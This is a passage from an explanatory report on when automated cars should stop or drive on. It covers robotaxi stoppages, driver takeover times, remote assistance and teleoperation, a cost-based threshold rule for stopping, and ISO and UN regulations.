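A car that stops in moving traffic can also cause a collision behind it. Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that videos showed other vehicles running into some of the stopped robotaxis, although police reported no injuries. In the United States, the NHTSA began investigating Cruise in December 2022 over rear-end collisions after hard braking and cars that blocked traffic. Other vehicles had often rear-ended Uber's test cars too, though not necessarily because of false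 braking.

The harder a car brakes, the larger the gap the driver behind needs to avoid hitting it. Suppose two cars are travelling at 108 km/h, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the car in front brakes equally hard, the driver behind needs a gap of at least 45 metres. If the car in front brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the European Commission's limit for an ordinary minimal-risk manoeuvre, 9 metres is enough.

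A car that brakes gently can still be hit after it stops. A driver approaching at 108 km/h needs about 100 metres to react and stop, and may have less than that if a bend or a truck hides the car. A 30-minute stop on an expressway also exposes the car to far more approaching drivers than a pause of a few seconds.

None of these records gives a rate of rear-end crashes per unexpected stop. To calculate one, researchers would need to know how often the cars braked without a good reason, including the times nobody hit them.

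### The case for stopping anyway

Companies defend these stops as the safer error. In Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023), a Cruise spokesperson said that being cautious when a car is unsure of the safest path is essential to preventing collisions. Waymo said that its cars stop for safety reasons and that such events are infrequent for the distance they drive.

This defence is strong on a slow city street, where waiting at a dark junction delays people but misjudging it may mean hitting someone at speed. Staying still would also have protected the pedestrian whom the Cruise car dragged. The defence is weaker on an expressway, where a stationary car is a serious hazard. It is weaker still when the car blocks an ambulance, because the person who may be harmed is not at the scene and will not appear in any crash report.

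It is also hard to check how infrequent the stops are. The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) states that the city did not know how many unexpected stops driverless cars had made there, because operators did not disclose the number. The Commission has since required companies to report stoppage events, but Waymo treats its quarterly figures as confidential. Waymo also withheld the count for the power cut at first, then released it voluntarily. Without the figures for an ordinary Saturday, nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 1,593 stops the power cut caused.

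City records have other gaps. Bus drivers in San Francisco have reported more than 100 problems with Waymos, and the engineer Missy Cummings estimates that each delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation of city documents. People report the cars that get in their way, so a car that stops in a quiet street for ten minutes may never enter the records. The reports also don't include the miles driven, so they can't be used to calculate a rate.

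The most important missing number is how many of the stops prevented a crash. If 10 of every 1,000 stops did, city records would contain up to 1,000 complaints and no trace of the 10 prevented crashes. Most of Waymo's cars eventually drove on, but their stops may still have been necessary, since a junction that was dangerous at first may have cleared while they waited.

Waymo could estimate how many crashes the stops prevented by replaying its logs in a simulator and letting each car drive on, though the result would depend on how the simulated drivers and pedestrians reacted. It could also compare actual crash rates at dark signals before and after its new policy of asking for fewer confirmations. If crashes do not become more common, the old checks were probably preventing few of them, but it will take many more crossings to establish that. Waymo said its cars made the 7,000 crossings during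 the power cut without incident, but the true crash rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,300.

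## Experiments on drivers and remote staff as the fallback

A car that can't interpret a scene often hands the decision to a person, either a driver on board or someone in a remote centre. People are good at interpreting unfamiliar scenes, but they need time to look first. In experiments, drivers take 2.7 seconds on average to start steering or braking after the car alerts them, and a few take more than 20. Remote staff can answer simple questions within seconds, but they miss more requests when several cars need help at once, and they depend on a wireless link that can fail.

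### How long drivers take to respond

In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and reads, watches a video or talks on the phone while the simulated car drives itself. The car then signals the volunteer to take over, and researchers time the response.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. They define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent. An earlier analysis that they cite found that average times across studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

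The table shows average takeover times, in seconds, from a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, as Liang and colleagues report them. All the takeovers were urgent.

| Traffic | Young, no other task | Young, on the phone | Older, no other task | Older, on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.58 | 2.76 | 2.41 | 2.62 |
| Medium | 3.32 | 3.70 | 3.41 | 3.25 |
| Heavy | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.56 |

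Heavy traffic added almost a second to drivers' takeover time, while the phone conversation added only about 0.15 seconds on average. But a conversation leaves the eyes free, so we can't infer much from this result about a driver who is playing a game. Differences between drivers were larger than either effect, with standard deviations of about 0.9 to 1.4 seconds. Because a few people take far longer than the rest, a car that allows only for the average driver will give slower drivers too little time.

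The type of alert also affects how quickly people respond. In another experiment in the review, people watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual alert and 1.88 seconds when the alert also vibrated. A car at 108 km/h travels about 16 metres in the time saved.

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) tests takeovers in front of roadworks, with warnings of 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds. It cites earlier evidence that drivers respond 0.2 to 0.3 seconds later for each extra second of warning, which leaves most of the extra time for braking or changing lane.

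Suppose that a car travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) warns its driver 4 seconds before a row of cones, and that the driver responds in the average time:

distance covered before the driver acts = 30 × 2.72 ≈ 82 metres

The warning came 120 metres before the cones, and 38 metres remain when the driver responds. Stopping takes 56 metres even with hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, so the driver has to change lane or hit the cones. A 10-second warning comes 300 metres before the cones. Even if the driver takes 1.2 to 1.8 seconds longer to respond than in the first case, between 164 and 182 metres remain, which is enough for a gentle stop.

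Some drivers would miss even that chance. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no urgency. A car at freeway speed would travel 771 metres during the slowest takeover, although that driver might have reacted faster if there had been cones ahead.

### Taking the wheel before understanding the scene

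Drivers can put their hands back on the wheel before they know what is happening. Liang and colleagues cite findings that this physical step takes about the same time in different scenarios, perhaps because it is largely a reflex. Understanding a lane closure takes more work, because the driver has to find the open lane, judge the speed of its traffic and look for a gap.

A fast takeover can therefore be unsafe. A driver who swerves within two seconds without checking the next lane has a short takeover time but may hit another car, so researchers also measure how hard drivers brake and steer, how much room they leave around obstacles and how close they come to a collision. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) adds questionnaires and eye tracking to assess how well drivers understand the scene, separately from how fast they react.

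Short warnings tend to produce quick but poor takeovers because drivers overreact. Longer warnings lead to steadier driving and fewer crashes, but only up to a point. If the request comes very early, the driver may see nothing wrong, take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose that the car should adapt the warning to the driver:

time allowed = predicted takeover time + safety buffer

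This would help slow or distracted drivers if the car can predict who they are. But the car must also detect the problem early enough, and the model described earlier for predicting disengagements typically gave only a second's warning.

### What drivers do when the car stops by itself

If a driver doesn't respond, the car may stop itself in a minimal-risk manoeuvre, and the driver may then interfere. Cortez, Large and Burnett (2021), in *What Just Happened?*, studied such stops in a driving simulator at the University of Nottingham. They were concerned that a driver absorbed in another activity might not expect the car to stop, and that nobody could predict whether the driver would try to intervene or what would happen next. Their study was qualitative, which suits learning how people interpret a stop but not estimating how often they interfere.

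Other simulator studies suggest that drivers often interfere. In a 2021 study by Burak Karakaya and Klaus Bengler, more than half of the drivers intervened while the car was steering or braking to reach a minimal-risk condition. Becker and colleagues (2022) found lower rates, between 15.7 and 25.5 per cent, when an automated car braked hard for a vehicle cutting in. Some of these interventions can cause collisions.

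*Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) combines four studies, including a video survey of drivers' preferences and a test of whether the car should block drivers' inputs. Drivers intervened mainly because they wanted a different manoeuvre from the one the car had chosen. Karakaya also tested a head-up display designed to support drivers' decisions, and concluded that information about traffic in the neighbouring lanes can reduce the risk of a collision.

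SAE International allows a Level 4 car to block the driver's inputs during the fallback if doing so reduces the risk of a crash. Blocking would stop a startled driver from swerving into traffic, but it would also stop an alert driver from correcting a car that had misread the scene. Cruise's car misread the scene when it pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. A car should block its driver only when it has good evidence that the driver's action is dangerous, such as when it detects a vehicle alongside.

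### How far simulator results carry over to real roads

Simulators let researchers repeat a dangerous scene safely, but people may respond differently when a crash could hurt them. Eriksson and colleagues (2017) found that drivers responded to takeover requests faster in real traffic than in a simulator. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, compared with 2.72 seconds in the broader literature. The manufacturers' figure probably comes mostly from trained test drivers who were already watching the road, so it doesn't show that an ordinary owner reading a book would be as fast.

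Experiments can also overstate how well drivers take over. For *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), volunteers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology had a ten-minute practice drive, then took over nine times while doing memory tasks. They knew more requests would come, whereas a car owner might go months without one. The operator in Tempe was not watching the road even though supervising the car was her job.

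Researchers can get closer to real conditions with a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a hidden person controls a car that seems to drive itself. *Human Factors of Driving Automation* (2023) used this method with 36 people to study whether drivers interrupt an automatic evasive manoeuvre. Such samples are too small to rule out uncommon reactions. Even if none of the 36 drivers interrupted, the true rate could be as high as 8 per cent.

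Comparisons between conditions, such as light and heavy traffic, probably generalize better than the exact times. None of these experiments supports the assumption that a distracted driver can rescue a car within a second or two.

### Answering a question, proposing a path and driving from afar

Human help for a driverless car has to come from outside the car. When remote staff answer a question or propose a path, the car still steers, brakes and avoids collisions on its own. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes in real time.

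Seven companies, including the driverless truck operator Aurora (2026), described their remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward J. Markey. The table combines these letters with delays that companies later reported to the senator's staff and that his office published in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the remote centre.

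| Company | One-way delay, milliseconds | Can staff drive the car? |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140, worst case 500 | No |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | No, except to prompt a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph |
| Nuro | 200 | No |
| Motional | 300 to staff, 80 back to the car | No |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 | No |
| Aurora | Not given | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), as a last resort |

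Waymo said it had never used its 2 mph function outside training.

Human help is useful because a person can interpret a scene that the software's training never covered. A remote worker who sees an arrow board and a row of cones can tell the car that the lane is closed. Human answers can also reduce the need for help later. Motional, for example, uses paths that people have reviewed as training data. The company wrote that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6 per cent now, because its cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These shares don't show whether the total number of requests fell.

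Every company told Markey that its cars would reject dangerous advice. A car can do this when its sensors detect the danger, for example by waiting for a cyclist to clear the path a remote worker proposed. It is much less protected against a wrong answer about what a scene means. In the Austin school-bus case that the NTSB is investigating, the car had asked for help because it was unsure, so it had little basis for rejecting the wrong answer. All seven companies refused to disclose how often staff intervene, so outsiders can't calculate how often the staff's answers are wrong.

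### Delay, workload and cars per operator

Remote driving is hard even with a good connection. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) explains that a distant driver can't feel the car's acceleration, the slope of the road or the response of the pedals, and may lose the video. Delay makes this worse. By Motional's figures, an image takes 0.3 seconds to reach the remote centre and a command takes 0.08 seconds to come back. A car travelling at 108 km/h would cover 11 metres in that time, not counting the person's reaction time. At 10 mph it would cover 1.7 metres.

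The office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no study has established a similar limit for remote assistance. In remote assistance, the wait for a person to answer usually matters more than the network delay. Waymo put its average response time at "a matter of seconds", which may still be too long for a fast car that is already close to traffic cones. Remote staff are more useful once the car has slowed or stopped, which is when Motional says most of its requests occur.

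Low speed does not make remote driving reliable either. Electrek (2026) counts three crashes of Tesla robotaxis with a remote operator driving. In July 2025, a car would not move forward, and an operator drove it over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator drove a car into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. Both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many remote drives ended without a crash, so these three cases don't give a crash rate.

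Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested how many requests one person can handle. They asked 23 volunteers to guide simulated cars through motorway roadworks. One to four cars requested help at once, and the volunteer had two minutes to deal with them all. The volunteers chose a path the car suggested, placed points for it to follow or drew a path with the mouse.

Volunteers missed more requests and left cars waiting longer when more requests came in at once. Their average workload rating rose from 5.5 out of 20 with one request to 9.5 with four. They rated choosing a suggested path as the least work, at 6.1, compared with 8.0 for placing points and 9.7 for drawing. They also missed the most requests when drawing, especially with four cars.

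The easiest method depends on the car suggesting a suitable path, which it may fail to do in edge cases. A car that has misread a lane closure might offer only paths into the closed lane, and the remote worker would then have to draw a different one. The experiment also left out network delay, and its volunteers were novices aged 18 to 28. Trained staff would probably do better, but the delay on a real connection would make the job harder.

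Most cars need no help at any given moment, so even with these limits a company doesn't need one worker for every few cars. Waymo's staffing figures work out at roughly 43 cars for each agent on duty. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that after the backlog during San Francisco's power cut, Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for such failures.

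### When the link fails

Suppose a car reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain and a remote driver takes over. If the connection drops halfway through, the automated driving system is left without a remote driver in a place it was not designed to handle. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that companies should allow remote driving only where the car can reach an adequate minimal-risk condition without the remote connection.

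They argue that a carmaker can't guarantee the mobile link to a remote driver because it doesn't control the network. Even a car with several connections depends on masts and on how many other people are using them. But the carmaker can design and test a separate on-board system that stops the car, so that the safety of remote driving depends on that system instead of the network.

The simplest such system would brake in a straight line. In earlier simulations, some of the same researchers found that this can be unsafe on a city street with another vehicle close behind. Brettin and colleagues therefore want the system to consider its surroundings. Other researchers have proposed that a remote driver should always keep a clear corridor ahead, long enough for the car to brake in, though this doesn't address traffic behind the car. Gentle braking takes only 2.5 metres at 16 km/h (10 mph), compared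 with 113 metres at 108 km/h.

A car may perceive roadworks well enough to stop safely in them but not well enough to drive through them. Stopping is easier because the car needs to find a safe place within a short distance, while driving through requires it to work out the whole temporary layout. But in a narrow lane between cones and fast traffic, there may be no safe place to stop. The rule would then forbid remote driving where the car most needs help, and the company would have to keep its cars away from the site or send someone to drive them out.

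## How to work out when stopping is safer than driving on

A car should stop when the expected harm from driving on is greater than the expected harm from stopping. Stopping in a freeway lane is much more dangerous than stopping beside a quiet kerb, so it requires much stronger evidence of danger. International standards limit how hard the car may brake and set how long it must wait for a driver, but they let manufacturers decide how much danger justifies a stop.

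### The rule for a single decision

Let p be the chance that driving on ends in harm, and C the size of that harm. A stop prevents a share e of the harm. This share is usually below 1, because the car may stop too late or in a place where the hazard can still reach it. The stop also causes some expected harm of its own, S, mostly through rear-end crashes but also through blocked traffic and delayed ambulances. The two options compare as follows:

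expected harm of driving on = pC

expected harm of stopping = p(1 − e)C + S

Stopping is better when its total is lower, which simplifies to:

peC > S

Dividing both sides by eC gives the safe-stop threshold, the value of p above which the car should stop:

p* = S / (eC)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that C = 1 and that a stop prevents 90 per cent of the harm, so e = 0.9. The threshold then depends on where the car would stop.

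| Stopping place | S | Threshold p* | About |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live freeway lane | 0.02 | 2.2% | 1 in 45 |
| Hard shoulder | 0.002 | 0.22% | 1 in 450 |
| Quiet kerb | 0.0002 | 0.022% | 1 in 4,500 |

If C = 1 stands for one serious crash, S = 0.02 means that one in 50 lane stops causes one. Nobody has published the real rate, so the table shows how the rule works, not where a manufacturer should set its thresholds.

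The chance p must also apply to a specific stretch of road. If the car could stop just as safely a kilometre further on, p should cover only that kilometre, because the car can decide again at the end of it.

### Why one fixed confidence level is wrong

Using the same threshold for p everywhere can cause both false stops and missed hazards. Suppose engineers program a car to stop whenever p exceeds 1 per cent. On a freeway without a shoulder, at p = 1.5 per cent, the car stops in its lane, where the expected harm is 0.0215, compared with 0.015 for driving on. Beside a quiet kerb, at p = 0.5 per cent, the same car drives on, with an expected harm of 0.005, about seven times the 0.0007 for stopping.

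A fixed level of perception confidence has the same fault. Being 99 per cent confident in a lane estimate doesn't measure how much harm an error would do. An error is worse if road workers are standing beyond the cones than if the closed lane is empty, and doubling C halves the threshold. The threshold also depends on e, the share of the harm that stopping would prevent. A car that detects floodwater well ahead can prevent nearly all the harm by stopping at the edge. If a truck is about to hit the car from the side, braking may prevent nothing, and when e is zero no level of danger justifies a stop.

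The result also depends on whose harm the manufacturer counts. A stop protects the passengers and people ahead, but it puts the drivers behind at risk and may delay an ambulance. A manufacturer that counts only its own cars' crashes will set S too low, and its cars will stop too readily in places where they block other people.

### Choosing where to stop

A car often has more than one place to stop. Suppose it can brake in its freeway lane now or continue a few hundred metres to a hard shoulder. Continuing exposes it to the danger for longer, so assume the shoulder stop prevents only 60 per cent of the harm. The table gives the expected harm of each choice.

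| Chance of harm, p | Drive on | Stop on shoulder | Stop in lane | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0024 | 0.0201 | Drive on |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.021 | Shoulder |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.03 | Lane |

The shoulder is the best choice when p is between 0.33 and 6 per cent. Having a shoulder available raises the value of p at which the car should stop in its lane from 2.2 to 6 per cent.

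This assumes that the car can cross to the shoulder safely, which is doubtful if its lane estimate has just failed. If the crossing adds 0.01 to the expected harm, stopping on the shoulder is best only between 2 and 2.7 per cent. A car that has lost track of the lane therefore has a reason to stop where it is, even though it would be safer once on the shoulder.

An industry group reached a similar ranking by judgement. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) ranks parking outside the traffic lanes above stopping in the car's path, but lists exceptions. These include cars that can't reach the roadside, because of a broken axle or stop-and-go traffic that outlasts the reserve battery, and cars that could still move but have lost reliable information, for instance when several redundant sensors contradict each other or a swarm of insects covers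 them. A flooded road is another exception. The consortium asked standards developers for criteria for when a car should give up trying to park and stop in its path.

In *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (2021), Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues argue that a car needs a hierarchy of minimal-risk conditions to cope with different degrees of damage. To judge whether a condition is acceptable, they consider how often cars resort to it, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves the stop.

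The last of these connects the car's decision to the company's recovery service:

S = harm while coming to a stop + harm per minute × minutes stationary

Suppose that stopping in a freeway lane carries a harm of 0.002 and each minute there adds 0.0009. If help takes 20 minutes, the total harm of stopping, S, is 0.02 and the threshold for stopping is 2.2 per cent. If help takes two minutes, S is 0.0038 and the threshold falls to 0.42 per cent. A company that can clear its cars quickly should therefore let them stop on weaker evidence.

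Simulations confirm that the details of the manoeuvre affect safety, but they don't yet provide values for S. Ferreira and Fallahi cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which the timing of the manoeuvre and the stopping strategy affected safety after a fault. Brettin and colleagues varied how hard the car braked and how fast the driver behind reacted in the earlier simulations that led them to reject simple straight-line braking on a city street.

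In *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems*, Ackermann (2023) developed an emergency system that checks a prepared stopping path for collisions and adjusts the car's speed along it. Ackermann left it to future work to evaluate which stopped state carries the least risk in a given situation. Comparing stopped states is harder than following one prepared path because the car has to estimate the dangers of places it has not yet reached.

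### Keeping a stopping place within reach

Suppose a car approaches a long bridge with no shoulder, and p for the crossing is 0.5 per cent. Before the bridge, the car can stop on the shoulder, where the threshold is 0.22 per cent, so it should stop. Once it is on the bridge, the threshold is 2.2 per cent, so it should keep going. A car that delays the decision by a few seconds can therefore end up taking a risk it should have avoided.

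To prevent this, the planner has to look ahead for the last good place to stop. A stored map can show where shoulders, exits and parking areas are, but a parked truck or a row of cones may block the one the car needs. At the first sign of slight uncertainty in its perception, the car can also move to the lane beside the shoulder while its perception still works. This makes a later stop easier without committing the car to stopping.

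The consortium's paper recommends a weaker safeguard, which is that a car should be able to make a controlled stop in its path at every point in its operational design domain, even if conditions change while it is trying to park. For example, a car travelling at 120 km/h should keep enough power in reserve to brake to a complete halt. This does not ensure that the car will have a good place to stop.

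### What slowing down is worth

Slowing down gives the car time to check its first alarm. Suppose that p is 2 per cent, just below the threshold for stopping in a freeway lane with no shoulder. If the car has to decide at once, it should drive on, with an expected harm of 0.02.

Now suppose that slowing allows a second check, which correctly identifies 90 per cent of dangerous scenes and 90 per cent of safe ones. If the check indicates danger, p rises to 15.5 per cent and the car should stop. Otherwise p falls to 0.23 per cent and it should drive on. The expected harm over both outcomes is:

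0.116 × 0.02 + 0.018 × 0.1 + 0.002 ≈ 0.006

The first term is the harm from stops, which happen in 11.6 per cent of cases. The second is the harm that those stops fail to prevent, and the third is the harm from dangerous scenes that the second check misses. Slowing down is worthwhile if the harm it causes, for example through rear-end crashes, is less than about 0.014.

Slowing also reduces C, because a car at 72 km/h has 56 per cent less kinetic energy than one at 108 km/h. But the calculation holds only if the second check doesn't repeat the first one's errors, and it might repeat them in the coned-off lane.

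At 108 km/h, a car that takes one second to confirm the alarm and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 143 metres to stop. If the first alarm comes only 100 metres before the cones, the car will still be travelling at about 66 km/h when it reaches them. Braking twice as hard would stop it in time, but would give the driver behind less room to stop. A late alarm therefore lowers e or raises S, and either change raises the threshold just as the danger becomes most urgent.

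### When a stopped car should move again

A car with a single threshold can switch repeatedly between stopping and driving. If p varies between 0.20 and 0.25 per cent beside a hard shoulder, a threshold of 0.22 per cent makes the car brake, accelerate and brake again. Engineers avoid this by setting a lower threshold for restarting than for stopping, so that the car switches only when the evidence has clearly changed.

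The lower level also follows from the costs. Once the car has stopped, it can't undo the harm of coming to a stop. It has to compare the expected harm of waiting longer, W, with the harm of pulling away, R, and the remaining danger ahead. It should move off when:

pC + R < W

Suppose that on a freeway shoulder W = 0.0015, and R = 0.001 because merging from a standstill into fast traffic is risky. The car should restart only if p is below 0.05 per cent, which is less than a quarter of its stopping threshold. If R exceeds W, the car should stay stopped even when the original problem has gone. In a live lane, W may be ten times larger, so the car should move as soon as it has a reasonably safe way out.

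Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, give the fullest treatment of this choice. They consider whether a car should stay where it is, rejoin traffic or "limp" to a better position with reduced ability. They see a strong case for moving a car that has stopped in a motorway lane, but note that the attempt can make things worse. The remote connection may drop halfway, the damaged car may swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who expect it to stay still may be surprised. If the car is on a shoulder, the operator may reasonably decide to leave it there even if it could drive. On city streets, slower traffic usually allows more time to decide.

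The reason for the stop also matters. A car that has stopped for heavy rain can wait for it to pass, but one that has stopped at a row of cones may have to wait until morning, so it needs a path around them or a person to help. Kröger and Brettin list almost 30 reasons for a minimal-risk manoeuvre, including poor markings and roadworks with special signals.

They examined five of the reasons in detail by holding two brainstorming sessions with up to eight knowledgeable participants and drawing trees of yes-or-no questions. In most cases the car could stop as intended, but many sequences ended with it driving again for a while to reduce the risk, sometimes with a partly defective system. This method is good at exposing situations that a designer has overlooked, but it can't show how often they happen, and the values in Kröger and Brettin's diagram of the risks are illustrative.

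They also find a weakness in relying on remote staff. An operator deciding whether the car can move depends mainly on data from the car's own sensors, which may have caused the stop. They still expect outside help to be indispensable while these cars are new. Their analysis covers private cars, and they note that a fleet adds problems, such as a shoulder with no room for several stopped cars.

### When the estimate of p is wrong

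The main objection to the rule is that p is least reliable in the rare scenes where it matters most. In the coned-off lane, the software may estimate p at 0.01 per cent when the true figure is 30 per cent, so the car would not stop even at the quiet-kerb threshold of 0.022 per cent. Lowering the threshold further would cause false stops on ordinary roads well before it was low enough to catch this error.

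One reply is to include the chance that the software has misunderstood the scene. Suppose that there is a 95 per cent chance that it is right and p is 0.01 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance that it is wrong and p is 30 per cent. The average is:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.3 ≈ 0.015

At 1.5 per cent, the car should pull onto a shoulder if it can do so easily, but should not stop in a live lane. The average is the correct figure to use because expected harm is proportional to p. But almost all of that average comes from the 5 per cent, a number that runtime monitors estimate poorly when a scene looks ordinary.

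A worst-case rule avoids probabilities by choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If driving on could lead to certain harm, its worst expected result is 1, compared with 0.12 for a lane stop, so the car stops. It would also stop in every other scene it could not prove safe. The rule treats the two options unequally, because it uses the worst value of p for driving on but an average value of S for stopping. The worst result of a lane stop is a fatal rear-end crash, and if the rule includes that, it may no longer favour either option.

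A milder version uses the highest p consistent with the car's record. To show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below the threshold for a live lane, the manufacturer would need about 135 similar scenes without harm. For the shoulder it would need about 1,350, and for the quiet kerb about 13,500. A scene the fleet has met only a few times would fail all three tests, so the car would stop at every opportunity. That is tolerable beside a kerb but dangerous in a freeway lane.

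Another rule limits regret, meaning the extra harm from having made the worse choice. If the car knows only that p lies between a low and a high value, the rule is to stop when:

(lowest p + highest p) / 2 > p*

The midpoint of a range of 0.1 to 3 per cent is 1.55 per cent. At that value, the car would stop on a shoulder but not in a live lane, whereas a rule based on the highest value alone would stop it in either. The midpoint rule is more balanced, but it still needs a range, and software that misreads the cones with high confidence will supply one that is too low.

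The objection is weaker when the stopping places differ greatly. In the example with a shoulder a few hundred metres ahead, the right choice was the same for any p between 0.33 and 6 per cent, so an estimate that was wrong by a factor of four in either direction could still lead to the right decision. A rough estimate is often good enough, but an error by a factor of 3,000 is too large.

Engineers can also set fixed limits on where and when the car drives before the trip, so the car does not have to judge the scene. Brettin and colleagues want to confine remote driving to places where the car can reach an adequate stop on its own. Kröger and Brettin suggest the same for automated driving. If stopping on a road would leave the car in an unacceptable position, perhaps the car should not drive there, even if it can handle the road.

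Such limits also help when estimates are poor, because a car that always has a quiet kerb within reach can act on evidence a hundred times weaker than a car that could stop only in a live freeway lane would need. Like the limits on Waymo's cars, these limits prevent some safe trips and may not cover unannounced closures.

Fixed limits are the strongest of these replies when the car can get the relevant condition from a map or a forecast. None of the replies helps a car that has no sign that anything is wrong.

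### What the standards require

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of ISO 23793, classifies minimal-risk manoeuvres for light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. In a straight stop (Type 1), the car brakes without following the lane, while in an in-lane stop (Type 2) it also steers to stay in the lane. Road-shoulder stops are a separate class, and Kröger and Brettin describe a draft second part of the standard that covers them. The car may switch types during the manoeuvre.

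The ISO text requires the car to stop in the safest achievable way instead of the quickest, and allows it to break traffic rules to do so, for example by stopping in a lane. But it excludes the decision to begin the manoeuvre, and therefore the threshold p*. ISO explains that too many different events can trigger the manoeuvre and that the industry has no general agreement on how to classify them.

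The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a physical barrier between opposing traffic and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The first version, in force from January 2021, limited them to 60 km/h. Under the version that took effect in January 2023, a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lane during a minimal-risk manoeuvre. This threshold makes sense because stopping in lane becomes more dangerous as traffic gets faster.

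When the system can't continue, it prompts the driver to take over. It must strengthen the warning within 4 seconds and, unless there is a severe failure, wait at least 10 seconds after the prompt before beginning a minimal-risk manoeuvre. During the manoeuvre, the car should brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The regulation classes braking above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre, for use when a collision is imminent. The system normally starts any lane change at least 3 seconds into the minimal-risk manoeuvre.

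Ten seconds is enough for most drivers in takeover experiments, but the car travels a long way in that time. If it holds 108 km/h while it waits for the driver, it covers 300 metres, then another 113 braking to a stop, for a total of 413. At 130 km/h, the total is 524 metres. The regulation lets the system slow down during the wait, and if a car at 108 km/h first brakes to 72 km/h, the total falls to about 263 metres.

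The regulation lists road construction and missing lane markings as examples of unplanned events, and the system must alert the driver as soon as it detects one. If the road ahead is blocked, the system doesn't have to wait out the 10 seconds before stopping, because it must always be able to stop for a blocked lane. These rules cover a car that recognises a coned-off lane, but if it follows the paint between the cones instead, it has detected neither an unplanned event nor a blockage, so it doesn't alert the driver.

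The table compares the two texts on the main decisions. The ISO entry on moving again comes from Kröger and Brettin's account of the standard.

| Decision | ISO 23793-1 | UN Regulation No. 157 |
|---|---|---|
| When to begin | Not covered | At least 10 seconds after an unanswered request, or at once after a severe failure |
| Where to stop | The safest achievable way of stopping | The place that reduces risk most in the circumstances |
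| When to move again | Only with human involvement | Only with manual input, and the system stays off until the next engine start |

Both are stricter about restarting than the European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles, which also accept the car's self-check. Requiring a person's approval prevents a faulty car from clearing itself to restart, but it can leave a sound car waiting in a live lane. ISO allows for ordinary pauses by not counting a temporary stop within the operational design domain as a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The manufacturer has to decide which stops are temporary and which are minimal-risk manoeuvres.

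### The UN's general regulation on automated driving

Regulation No. 157 covers only motorway-style lane keeping. The UN's new general regulation, No. 185, applies to a much wider range of vehicles, including cars, buses and trucks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UN vehicle forum approved it in June 2026, but the six-month objection period runs from the UN notice of 30 July, so it can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. Countries can also give notice that they will not apply it from that date.

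Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs describes the regulation's "mitigated risk condition" as a full stop with the parking brake on and perhaps the hazard lights flashing. Under the guidance, how the car reaches that state would depend on the situation and the system's abilities. In May 2026, negotiators for a parallel global technical regulation proposed a braking figure of 4 metres per second squared for part of the fallback requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

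The guidance was also still a draft in the spring, and the working group expected to restructure and refine it for its September session (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

Manufacturers therefore still have to estimate p, C, e and S, rank the stopping places on each road and decide how much doubt should trigger a stop. Rules limit these choices. Regulation No. 157, for example, forbids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so a manufacturer whose cars regularly drove into closed lanes could not defend its threshold merely by citing the braking limit. But two cars that meet the same rules could respond differently to the same row of cones, with one braking in its lane and the other continuing to the next exit.

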